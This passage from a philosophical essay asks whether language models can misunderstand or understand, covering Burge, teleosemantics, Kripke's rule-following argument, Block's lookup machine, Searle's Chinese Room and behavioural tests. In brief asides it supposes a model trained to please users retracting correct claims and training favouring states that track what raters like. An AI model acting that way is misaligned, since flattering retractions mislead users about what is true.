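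Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, sensations and history of hearing and saying the word, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to some ailments outside the joints. The word has a broader meaning there, and the patient has had no other way to acquire the concept of arthritis. Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis, and that what he says about his thigh may well be true. The patient is the same internally in both cases, but what he is thinking differs because other people use the word differently.

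Burge's actual patient has the concept of arthritis while misunderstanding it, so a thinker need not know the correct definition of a concept to have it. This is compatible with Davidson's weaker requirement that the thinker have many true beliefs about the subject, since Burge gives the patient plenty of them, and someone who thought arthritis was a village would hardly be thinking about the disease.

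The patient accepts the doctor's correction instead of explaining that he meant something else. This counts against a critic who replies that the patient has a private concept that covers thighs, and that he used nonstandard English to express a true belief.

A language model learned "arthritis" from writers who mostly used it in the standard way. If public usage can fix what a patient thinks, perhaps it can also fix what a model's states are about, and so make them wrong. That depends on whether the model defers to public usage as the patient does. If a model withdraws its claim about the thigh when a user quotes a dictionary, that may not show deference, because a model trained to please its users might withdraw a correct claim just as readily.

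### How a state can be wrong

Burge takes for granted that the patient's thoughts are about something. Philosophers have also asked how any physical state, in a brain or a network, can be about one thing and not another. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that this makes error impossible, because every apparent mistake becomes a correct use of a broader concept. For example, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Intuitively, this person's CAT state is about cats, so it misrepresents the paper. But if CAT represents whatever causes it, and paper has caused it, then CAT represents cats or crumpled paper, and the person was right.

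Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "cats or crumpled paper". It also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If hearing a friend talk about a childhood dog reminds someone of their own childhood cat, talk of dogs has caused a CAT state, but that state is not about talk of dogs.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the problem undermines the claim that large neural networks are converging on the structure of reality. Some base this claim on findings that large models of different designs organise their inputs in increasingly similar ways. Landau and Keren say that similar patterns of activity do not settle what any pattern represents, or which of its occurrences are errors. They cite a mathematical proof that larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental correlation. If a state in a network becomes active for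 dogs and also for horses in poor light, a researcher can't determine from the correlation alone whether the network mistakes horses for dogs or correctly detects the category "dog or horse in poor light".

The best-known answers appeal to function. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection favoured pineal glands for doing so. A thing can therefore fail to perform its function, and a theory of error has to allow for such failure.

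Fred Dretske starts from indication, which leaves no room for error: a state R indicates a condition C only if, given certain background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1.

A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ever ring it. On Dretske's account, a state represents a condition by having the *function* of indicating it. The state acquired this function by indicating the condition in the past, and it misrepresents when it later occurs without the condition.

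Dretske saw a difficulty in his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from oxygen, which harms them. A bar magnet held above the water will lead them up to their deaths. This is misrepresentation if the tiny magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free water. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they did so accurately and the bacteria were unlucky. Selection favoured both functions, because the magnets helped the bacteria find oxygen-free water by tracking the magnetic field.

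Dretske's solution at one stage was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, its state is tied to that thing rather than to a fixed list of cues. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, which fixes the list. A similar objection seems to apply to a language model whose developers have frozen its weights.

Ruth Millikan looks instead at the consumer of a representation, the system that acts on it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explains her idea with monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps the monkeys survive when that predator is present. If a falling branch sets off the eagle call, the call is still about eagles, so it is false. The machinery that moves the bacteria needs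 oxygen-free water, not magnetic north as such, so on Millikan's theory the bar magnet does cause an error.

Both theories rely on history, so Davidson's case of Swampman is a problem for them. Swampman is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. It has the original's internal organisation but no history of selection, so on these theories its states would have no content. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's view that Swampman's states would lack settled content at first but could acquire it as Swampman interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. Language models did not evolve, but they do learn in training, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes that training as a form of artificial selection that could give their states functions.

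If so, the puzzle about the bacteria applies here too. Training favours states that help predict text or earn good ratings. A state that tracks what users want will usually help with this, and so will one that tracks which phrases raters tend to like.

Mendelovici (2012) raises a different objection in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. It is at least possible that nothing is really coloured and that human colour vision gets the world wrong in the same way every time. Mendelovici argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have trouble allowing for this. Philosophers still disagree about how successful such theories have been. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University said that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem, but the post credits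 the theories with important progress.

Even a successful theory of this kind would not by itself explain misunderstanding, which requires a state that misrepresents what somebody meant. If designers can confer functions, a thermostat's sensor has the function of indicating the room's temperature, so the lamp makes it misrepresent that temperature, but not what anybody meant.

### Examples that fit more than one rule

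Meanings are harder to determine than temperatures, because an instruction usually covers cases that nobody has considered yet. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series and then asks him to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil sincerely believes that he has been going on in the same way. He has understood the order as people would normally understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on". The teacher's examples and the pupil's numbers up to 1000 all fit both rules.

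Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out in detail. Suppose that someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

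All of the person's earlier sums fit quus as well as they fit addition, so the sceptic suggests that the answer faithful to past usage is 5. Kripke agrees that this is absurd, but he asks what fact about the person makes it false. The sceptic allows perfect memory and complete access to the person's mind and behaviour, so the problem is not missing information.

Kripke considers several candidates and rejects them all. The person may have learned a general instruction, such as how to count out two piles of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret the word "count" in the same way. The person may be disposed to answer 125, but people have no dispositions to add numbers too long to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus to agree with addition until that point and diverge afterwards. Dispositions also seem to be the wrong kind of fact, since they concern what a person *will* answer,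 and meaning is supposed to settle what the person *should* answer. Calling addition the simpler hypothesis doesn't help, because the sceptic wants to know what fact the hypothesis describes.

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, does without such a fact. On this view, people count as meaning addition when their answers hold up in a community that checks and corrects them. Many philosophers reject this and either defend a more sophisticated dispositional theory or hold that meaning something is a basic fact that need not be reduced to other facts.

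Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to trained networks, with the finite training data in place of a person's past sums. They tested models on additions longer than any in the training data. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to the trained length and collapsed beyond it. They also examined six existing methods for improving performance on longer sums. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the sudden drop. Barman and colleagues reason that a model that had acquired the rule might make gradually more mistakes as numbers grew longer, as a tired person would, whereas a sudden collapse suggests it had learned something specific to the lengths it had seen.

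This is decent evidence about what those models compute, but Kripke's argument does not depend on it. A network that added correctly at every length anyone tested would still fit infinitely many rules that differ from addition at untested lengths. The failures count as errors only because the researchers wanted addition, since the network's answers always match the function it actually computes.

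The same thing can happen with ordinary instructions. "Next Friday" may mean the coming Friday or the Friday of next week. On a weekend, both readings give the same day, but on a Wednesday they are a week apart. Suppose every booking request in a model's training data was written on a Saturday or Sunday. The data then fit both readings and do not determine which ticket is right when a user asks on a Wednesday for a train "next Friday".

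### Four standards and one stop sign

Something other than the training data has to make a response wrong. There are at least four candidates: what the speaker intended, what the words publicly mean, what the designers built the system to do, and what function the system's own states have.

Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), discuss a network used to detect stop signs. Someone alters a sign, perhaps with a few stickers, and the network no longer recognises it. Cappelen and Dever point out that this is a misclassification, as most people would call it, only if the network detects stop signs rather than some property S that the signs it accepts have in common. If it detects S, it has answered correctly, because the altered sign lacks S.

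To see how the four standards differ, suppose a car manufacturer designed the network to make cars stop where the law requires. A film company later uses it to search photographs for "stop sign", but wants only signs in perfect condition. One photograph shows the altered sign at a junction, and the network rejects it.

| Standard | What bears on the case | Was the network right to reject the sign? |
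|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention | The film company wants undamaged signs | Yes |
| Public meaning | A stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign | No |
| Designer's purpose | Drivers must still halt at the sign | No |
| System's own function | Training may have favoured detecting stop signs or detecting S | Unsettled |

Public meaning and the designer's purpose lead to the same answer for this photograph, but they would lead to different answers for a sign lying in a scrapyard, because it is still a stop sign but no car has to obey it. When the question is whether a system misunderstood an instruction, the speaker's intention is the strongest candidate for the standard, since a misunderstanding is by definition a departure from the intended meaning. But people use the other standards too. A user who misspoke is at fault by the standard of public meaning, and an engineer who writes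 a bug report usually has the designer's purpose in mind.

The designer's purpose can also change while the machine stays the same. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a coin detector in an American drinks machine that enters a certain internal state when it accepts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into that state, it has made a mistake. Someone then ships the detector to Panama, where the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 are indistinguishable from US quarters to a standard vending machine. If the local drinks company chose the detector for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it is right to accept them from the first coin onwards, and American quarters now count as slugs. If the detector arrived by accident, with the same internal workings, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones may mean something once somebody puts it to use.

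### Correct for whom?

Many philosophers will say that the coin detector makes mistakes only figuratively, because the standard it fails to meet is its owners'. On their view, real misunderstanding requires a standard that holds for the system itself.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, defends this view with the example of someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copyist is conscious and acts on purpose, but the copy has meaning only for an Egyptologist who can read it. If the copyist's hand slips and changes a word, the error in meaning likewise exists only for someone who can read the text. Krzanowski argues that language models are in the same position, since their training optimises probabilities and doesn't commit them to anything.

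One objection is that models inherit meaning from the human writing they learn from. Krzanowski answers that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would be just as fluent. This shows that fluency is not enough for meaning, but not that a model trained on meaningful text has learned only fluency. Krzanowski grants that standards could in principle emerge in a sufficiently complex system, but says that nobody has explained how purely formal operations would produce them and that current models have no mechanism that would.

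In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio argues that a system can be right or wrong for itself only if it has a place in a practice where others can challenge it, sanction it and hold it to what it said. When people use language models, the people do all of this. Some models can describe habits that researchers trained into them, or sometimes report a concept that researchers inserted into their internal activity. Fenoglio accepts these results but regards them as facts about causes, which give a model no standing in the practice. Fenoglio deliberately sets a condition that no behaviour could meet, but leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a place.

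Dennett would reject the demand. He imagines someone who wants to live in the 25th century and builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until 2401. The robot has to find energy and avoid dangers that its designer could not foresee, and it may come to look as if it has goals of its own, although they all derive from the designer's. Dennett argues that people are in the same position, because natural selection designed them as survival machines for the benefit of their genes. If the robot's mistakes are only metaphorical because the standard for them comes from its designer, then human mistakes are only metaphorical too, because their standard comes from natural selection.

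Defenders of functional theories can reply less drastically that if training gives a network's states functions, the network can fail to fulfil them without anyone noticing, just as a damaged pineal gland malfunctions whether or not anyone judges it. Krzanowski might answer that the gland's failure does not matter to the gland, and that understanding requires a system that could in principle recognise its own mistakes. Coding agents do something like this when they revise their interpretation of a task after a test fails, though people usually decide what the tests are for.

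Davidson similarly held that a living creature has beliefs only if it can recognise that a belief may be mistaken, and that this takes language. In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies argues that each of Davidson's attempts to tie thought to language, on its most plausible reading, has at least one premise that empirical evidence can refute. If animals without language do have beliefs, a system may be able to get things wrong without having any idea of what a mistake is.

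## Whether a correct response shows understanding

A correct response can come from a misunderstanding, as when one of the seven backup agents misread its instruction but still deleted the right file. Even so, people routinely infer understanding from correct responses. A teacher does this when marking an exam, and so does a Sheffield United supporter who says "United" to a chatbot and gets an answer about the right club.

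The supporter might take the answer as proof, on the grounds that nothing could respond that way without understanding. Or the supporter might take it as evidence, which makes understanding more likely but leaves room for other explanations. How good the evidence is depends on those explanations. Suppose that the chatbot either understands the supporter (U) or is guessing (G). A right answer (R) changes the odds as follows:

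odds of U against G, after R = odds before × P(R | U) / P(R | G)

If a chatbot that understands names the right club 95% of the time, and one that tosses a coin between two clubs is right 50% of the time, each right answer multiplies the odds that a chatbot understands rather than tosses a coin by 1.9. Ten right answers in unrelated conversations multiply those odds by about 600. This is strong evidence against coin-tossing, but if all ten users supported Sheffield, it doesn't rule out a chatbot that always says "Sheffield" or even make one less likely.

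### Right answers by the wrong route

In 1976, the philosopher Brian Loar described a case in which someone could give a correct answer without understanding. Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. That man is now being interviewed on television, but neither of them recognises him. Smith says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train. If somebody showed Jones a row of photographs and asked which man Smith had called a stockbroker, Jones would point to the right one without having understood what Smith said.

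Jones's mistake would show only in what he did next. If he wanted to hear more about the stock market, he might wait for the morning train when he could turn up the television. Philosophers disagree about what the case implies for the meaning of words like "he", but even some who reject the stronger conclusions agree with Loar that Jones did not understand.

Jones at least gave Smith's remark a meaning, but Clever Hans, a horse that became famous in Berlin in the early 1900s, probably gave none to the sums people set him. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he was right often enough to convince many visitors that he could do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners tended to lean forward to watch the hoof and, without noticing, to straighten up very slightly when the taps reached the right number,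 which was Hans's cue to stop.

Another hundred correct sums would not have exposed this, because a horse that reads posture would get them right just as a horse that does arithmetic would. The two probabilities in the formula are therefore about equal, and each right answer multiplies the odds by about 1. Pfungst made progress by looking for conditions in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, such as when the questioner did not know the answer.

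### Turing's open-ended exam

One remedy is to let the questioner ask anything. Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

Turing compared the imitation game to an oral exam, which he thought reveals whether someone "really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot fashion'" (Rapaport, 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The candidate says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. A candidate who had only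 memorised the poem would have had trouble with either question.

Turing probably did not intend the imitation game as a definition of thinking. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) notes that Turing offered it as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. McDermott also cites a 1952 radio broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass was "near enough" to asking whether machines think, though not the same.

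One weakness of the imitation game is that its judges can be fooled. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that played a psychiatrist by looking for keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block argues that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its judges are.

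Block therefore removes the judge from Turing's test and attacks a version in which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He says "capacity" because an intelligent being might be paralysed or prefer to act stupid. A system that met this definition would be about as favourable a case as anyone could construct for inferring a mind from behaviour, since it would respond sensibly to every question it could have been asked as well as to those it was asked.

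### A machine that looks up its replies

Block then describes a machine that has this capacity and, he thinks, no intelligence. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second party's contributions are sensible. They may model the second party on Block's Aunt Bertha. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. This continues for an hour.

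His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle list all the sensible ones.
3. A machine that searches this list has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
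5. So intelligence is not the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.

The one-hour length is arbitrary, because the same method works for any length fixed in advance. Block adds that requiring conversations of unlimited length would not help, since people die and could not pass such a test either.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Block supports it with the example of a chess player, Jones (a different Jones from Loar's), who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once people learn this, they stop taking the games as a sign that Jones is good at chess. Similarly, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

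Block writes about intelligence, but his argument applies equally to understanding. He himself mentions a person who speaks only English and memorises a stock of replies in Chinese. He accepts that Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles could be intelligent, so he does not require a machine to think as people do. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies is not enough for intelligence.

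McDermott rejects the fourth premise. Suppose a program modelled a human mind. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could in principle turn it into a giant table that gives the same replies, without any programmer having thought up those replies. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

This answers the complaint that the machine's cleverness belongs to its programmers. But Block says in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, because it processes questions so simply. Rewriting a program to give the same outputs may remove the processing that mattered. Storing EQUATION's answers in a table would produce something much like LOOK-UP, and Dr Decode would think less of it than of EQUATION.

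Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered one possible sign, that a machine with last year's recordings could not discuss this year's news, but answered that an intelligent castaway could not do so either.

### Too large to exist

Block's machine could not be built. Suppose that at each point in a conversation any of 20 words might come next. A conversation of just 100 words could then go in

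20¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹³⁰

different ways. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even with one entry on every atom the table would need 10⁵⁰ universes. Block's own estimate for an hour, with 100 sentences and 10¹⁵ meaningful options for each, is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, defends Turing's test by calculating how long a machine that memorises its replies could keep up a conversation. There are 2ᴸ possible messages of L bits, so the storage the machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A machine that can store N bits can therefore handle conversations of only about log₂ N bits. Shieber takes the capacity of the universe to be at most 10¹²⁰ bits, then raises it to 10²⁰⁰ to leave a wide margin. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is below 700, which is about 140 words of English at roughly one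 bit per character. A memorising machine as large as the universe would therefore run out of replies in under a minute of ordinary speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also allowed for the time signals take to travel inside such a machine, and his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the resulting limit at a few seconds.

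A judge can try only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations, so Shieber relies on random sampling. He calculates that if a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing well in more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones is below one in 10²⁷. But real judges ask the kinds of question that people usually ask rather than choosing at random, and Block suggests that a modest table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do about as well as an ordinary, easily bored human being. Shieber's argument rules out pure memorisation, but detecting a mixture of memorisation and tricks requires other tests.

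Block did not think the size of his machine weakened his argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to defeat such a claim. Every known vertebrate species has both a heart and kidneys, so a heartbeat in a vertebrate is excellent evidence of kidneys. But this does not mean that having kidneys consists in having a heart.

So Block and Shieber can both be right. Pfungst could expose Hans by changing the conditions, but no question will expose Block's machine, because it answers everything as an intelligent speaker would. However, the probability that the judge is talking to such a machine is effectively zero before the conversation starts, because the machine can't exist. Sensible replies over a long and searching conversation are therefore very good evidence that something other than lookup is producing them. McDermott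 quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who also defend Turing on the grounds that he needed his test to work in the actual world, not in every possible one.

"Something other than lookup" is still a long way from understanding, though. Clever Hans used something other than lookup too.

### Searle's Chinese Room

A defender of AI could accept Block's whole argument and reply that his machine just has a bad program. Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument against this reply in *Minds, brains, and programs*, where he claims that no program would be good enough.

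Searle had in mind work by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could do the same because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants.

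Searle then imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English, which he can. He follows the rules to hand out Chinese symbols in response to the ones that come in, identifying every symbol only by its shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch "a story", another batch "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's and as good as the ones he gives about English stories. But he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.

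Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run any such program by following its rules by hand.
3. While running it, Searle would not understand Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he regards human beings as machines that do, and he allows that other materials might also produce understanding. He argues that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, while a program has only syntax (rules for arranging symbols) and no semantics (what the symbols mean). He does not say which of these causal powers produce understanding.

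### Three replies and Searle's answers

Researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this reply attributes the understanding to a distributed system. The researchers accepted that Searle understands no Chinese but denied that he is what runs the program.

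Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head, so he no longer needs the room. The man now contains the entire system and still does not understand Chinese. Searle argues that the system can't understand Chinese either, since it is just a part of him.

That last step is doubtful. A laptop can run software that imitates an old games console. The laptop's operating system can't read the console's games, but the imitated console can, even though it is only part of what the laptop is doing. If something similar is true of the man, he might honestly deny knowing any Chinese while a system he was running knew it. Searle replies that the English-speaking part of the man knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the man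 can tell about the symbols, and the dispute is about whether the system understands more than he does.

Searle's case is stronger when he asks for a positive reason to believe that the system understands. As far as he can see, defenders of the systems reply can cite only its correct answers, and the argument was supposed to settle whether correct answers are enough. He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks that it understands anything. The systems reply therefore stops the Chinese Room from being a proof, but it gives no reason to think that such a room would understand Chinese.

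The robot reply, from Yale, proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it can see and act. Searle first answers that this gives up the claim he was attacking, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still learns no Chinese. Anyone persuaded by the systems reply will again object that Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it.

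The brain-simulator reply came from Berkeley and MIT. Suppose the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Denying that the machine understands then seems close to denying that she does. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in her brain. When he turns the right valves, the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the causal properties that produce understanding.

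Intuitive reactions to the water pipes may be unreliable. Block reports an objection that the philosopher William Lycan made to a similar thought experiment. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside a living person's brain would see moving particles and nothing that looked like an experience, yet the person would be having one. Block thinks a thought experiment can avoid this objection by using one clerk instead of a crowd, but he disagrees with Searle about the general lesson. He thinks some systems that work by having a small person shuffle symbols would be intelligent, and that what counts is whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among human mental states.

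Searle accepts correct responses as evidence of understanding, but not as proof, even when the right program produces them. If a robot behaved like a human being over a wide range of situations, he writes, it would be rational and even "irresistible" to credit it with mental states, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. People would stop doing so if they learned that it was running a program. When critics ask how he knows that other people understand Chinese, if not from their behaviour, he replies that he is asking what understanding is, not how anyone detects it.

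### A room without a rule book

A language model's developers write a fairly short program for multiplying and adding numbers. Training then sets the weights, which determine most of the model's behavior, so nobody writes the rules that the model follows.

Strictly speaking, this makes no difference to Searle's premises. He wrote that his argument applied to any simulation that a Turing machine could run, which includes every program for a digital computer. A person in a room could do the arithmetic by hand from a printout of the weights and still not know what the resulting token meant. With a hundred billion weights, two steps of arithmetic for each weight and one step per second, a single token would take more than 6,000 years. But Searle's room, like Block's machine, only needs to be possible in principle.

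Robert Wright argues in Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* that language models undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. He imagines a map of animals with lethality on one axis and speed on the other. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10), so the rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion than to the tiger. During training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, on which "shoe" is close to "boot" and far from "tree". Wright concludes that the model connects words with meanings, and so has the semantics that Searle said programs lack. Searle's rule book has only instructions for exchanging one string of symbols for another, without such a map. Wright answers the objection that the map relates words only to other words by pointing to models that accept images and can identify an apple through a phone's camera.

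Wright's argument has little force against Searle's numbered premises. The person in the room would see the pair (8, 3) without the labels on the axes, and would learn nothing about snakes by calculating distances. Searle had already dealt with the camera in his answer to the robot reply. The contrast with older programs is also less sharp than Wright suggests, since Searle says Schank's programs represented what people know about restaurants.

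Wright's point gives the systems reply more support. Searle complained that its defenders' only reason for crediting the system with understanding was that it answered correctly. If researchers find that a network organises words by the properties of the things they stand for, and uses that organisation to choose its answers, the defenders have a second reason. The analogy with Block's machine is also weaker, because no programmer thought of the model's replies in advance. Much of the cleverness in those replies may still belong to the people who wrote the training text, and a model that had stored enough of that text could look much more capable than it was.

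### A proof that nobody had written

One way to test for stored answers is to ask a question that nobody has answered. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed proof checkers, programs that verify a proof step by step.

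The problem concerns transformations of a space. When a globe spins, the points on its axis stay on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space (technically, every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space) must also have a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point at its centre. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing a transformation without one.

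The model can't have looked up the counterexample, because nobody had found one before. Nor can it have picked up the answer from its questioners, as Hans did, since they didn't know it. Persuasive wording is also much less likely to fool a proof checker than Weizenbaum's secretary. Blind trial and error fails for the same reason as Block's table, which is that there are too many possible texts. Even 100 words with 20 options each allow 10¹³⁰ texts, and five pages contain far more than 100 words. The model may well have retrieved known techniques and combined them in a new way, as human mathematicians also do.

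Whether the model understands what it proved depends on the account of understanding. If understanding consists of abilities, the proof demonstrates a striking one, but someone who understands these transformations should also be able to say which step would fail under a weaker assumption, or adapt the construction to a related problem. A single proof doesn't show whether the model can do these things. If understanding consists of internal structure, the proof suggests that the model has some structure suited to the problem, but not what that structure is.

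The history requirement is hard to apply to this proof, because no mathematician has causal contact with an infinite-dimensional space, and learning from other people's mathematics may be as close as anyone gets. The proof also can't show whether its author experienced anything, since a valid proof reads the same whether or not the author felt something on finding it. Searle could accept every line and still object that a person with a printout of the model's weights, and enough time, would have produced the same five pages without understanding any of them.

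The proof is also evidence about only a narrow kind of task. Mathematicians had stated the invariant subspace problem so exactly that there was almost nothing to misread, whereas an instruction such as "delete the old backups" leaves more room for misunderstanding.

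## Behavioural tests of understanding

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by changing the conditions, and the same approach works for language models. Suppose an agent has deleted the right files after being told to "delete the old backups". An examiner would learn little by repeating the instruction in the same folder, and more by rewording it or changing its meaning. The agent should do the same thing if the instruction is only reworded, and something else if its meaning changes.

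Researchers have tried to build such changes into fixed tests. In a Winograd schema, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, replacing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Because the sentences are otherwise identical, a program that merely associated words was supposed to fail. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, and by 2019 language models were scoring about 90% on it.

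SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks that included Winograd schemas, came out the same year. Models passed its human baseline in early 2021. Chen and colleagues cite its leaderboard as one that purports to compare how well systems understand texts. But a high score on a fixed set of questions is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned patterns specific to that set, or its training text may have included the questions.

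### What a test has to vary

The simplest change is to the wording. An agent that understands "delete the old backups" should respond in the same way to "get rid of the backups we've replaced". But a model's answers can also vary by chance, so the examiner should repeat the original question before attributing a different answer to the wording. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested each model on each physics question 30 times. GPT-5.2 answered a question about a pendulum in free fall correctly in only 60% of its runs. Two Gemini models answered it correctly every time, and they also answered both the original and reworded versions of another question correctly every time.

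Surface features are harder to control. If the name of every file worth keeping ends in "final", an agent can pick the right files by name without considering what the user wants. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a Santa Fe Institute study in which reasoning models (language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering) did very well on visual analogy puzzles by using surface shortcuts. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers, wants systems to reach right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them on new problems. To detect a shortcut, an examiner needs cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, such as a worthless file whose name ends in "final".

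A counterfactual premise makes familiar answers wrong. Someone who understands why objects fall should be able to say what would happen if gravity pushed them upwards. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested models on invented worlds with their own physics. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three trials out of five, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. The ranking means little with so few trials. In both of its failures, Claude stated the world's rules correctly, then dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them in a form it could apply.

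Researchers test models on unfamiliar cases to rule out memorised answers. In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa mentions asking a model what order to stack things in to balance a marble on a beach ball on a pot on some grass. Models answer correctly, although that question was presumably not in their training data. But the question lists the objects from top to bottom, so a model could answer by reversing the list. A better test would name the objects in a random order and ask for a stable stack.

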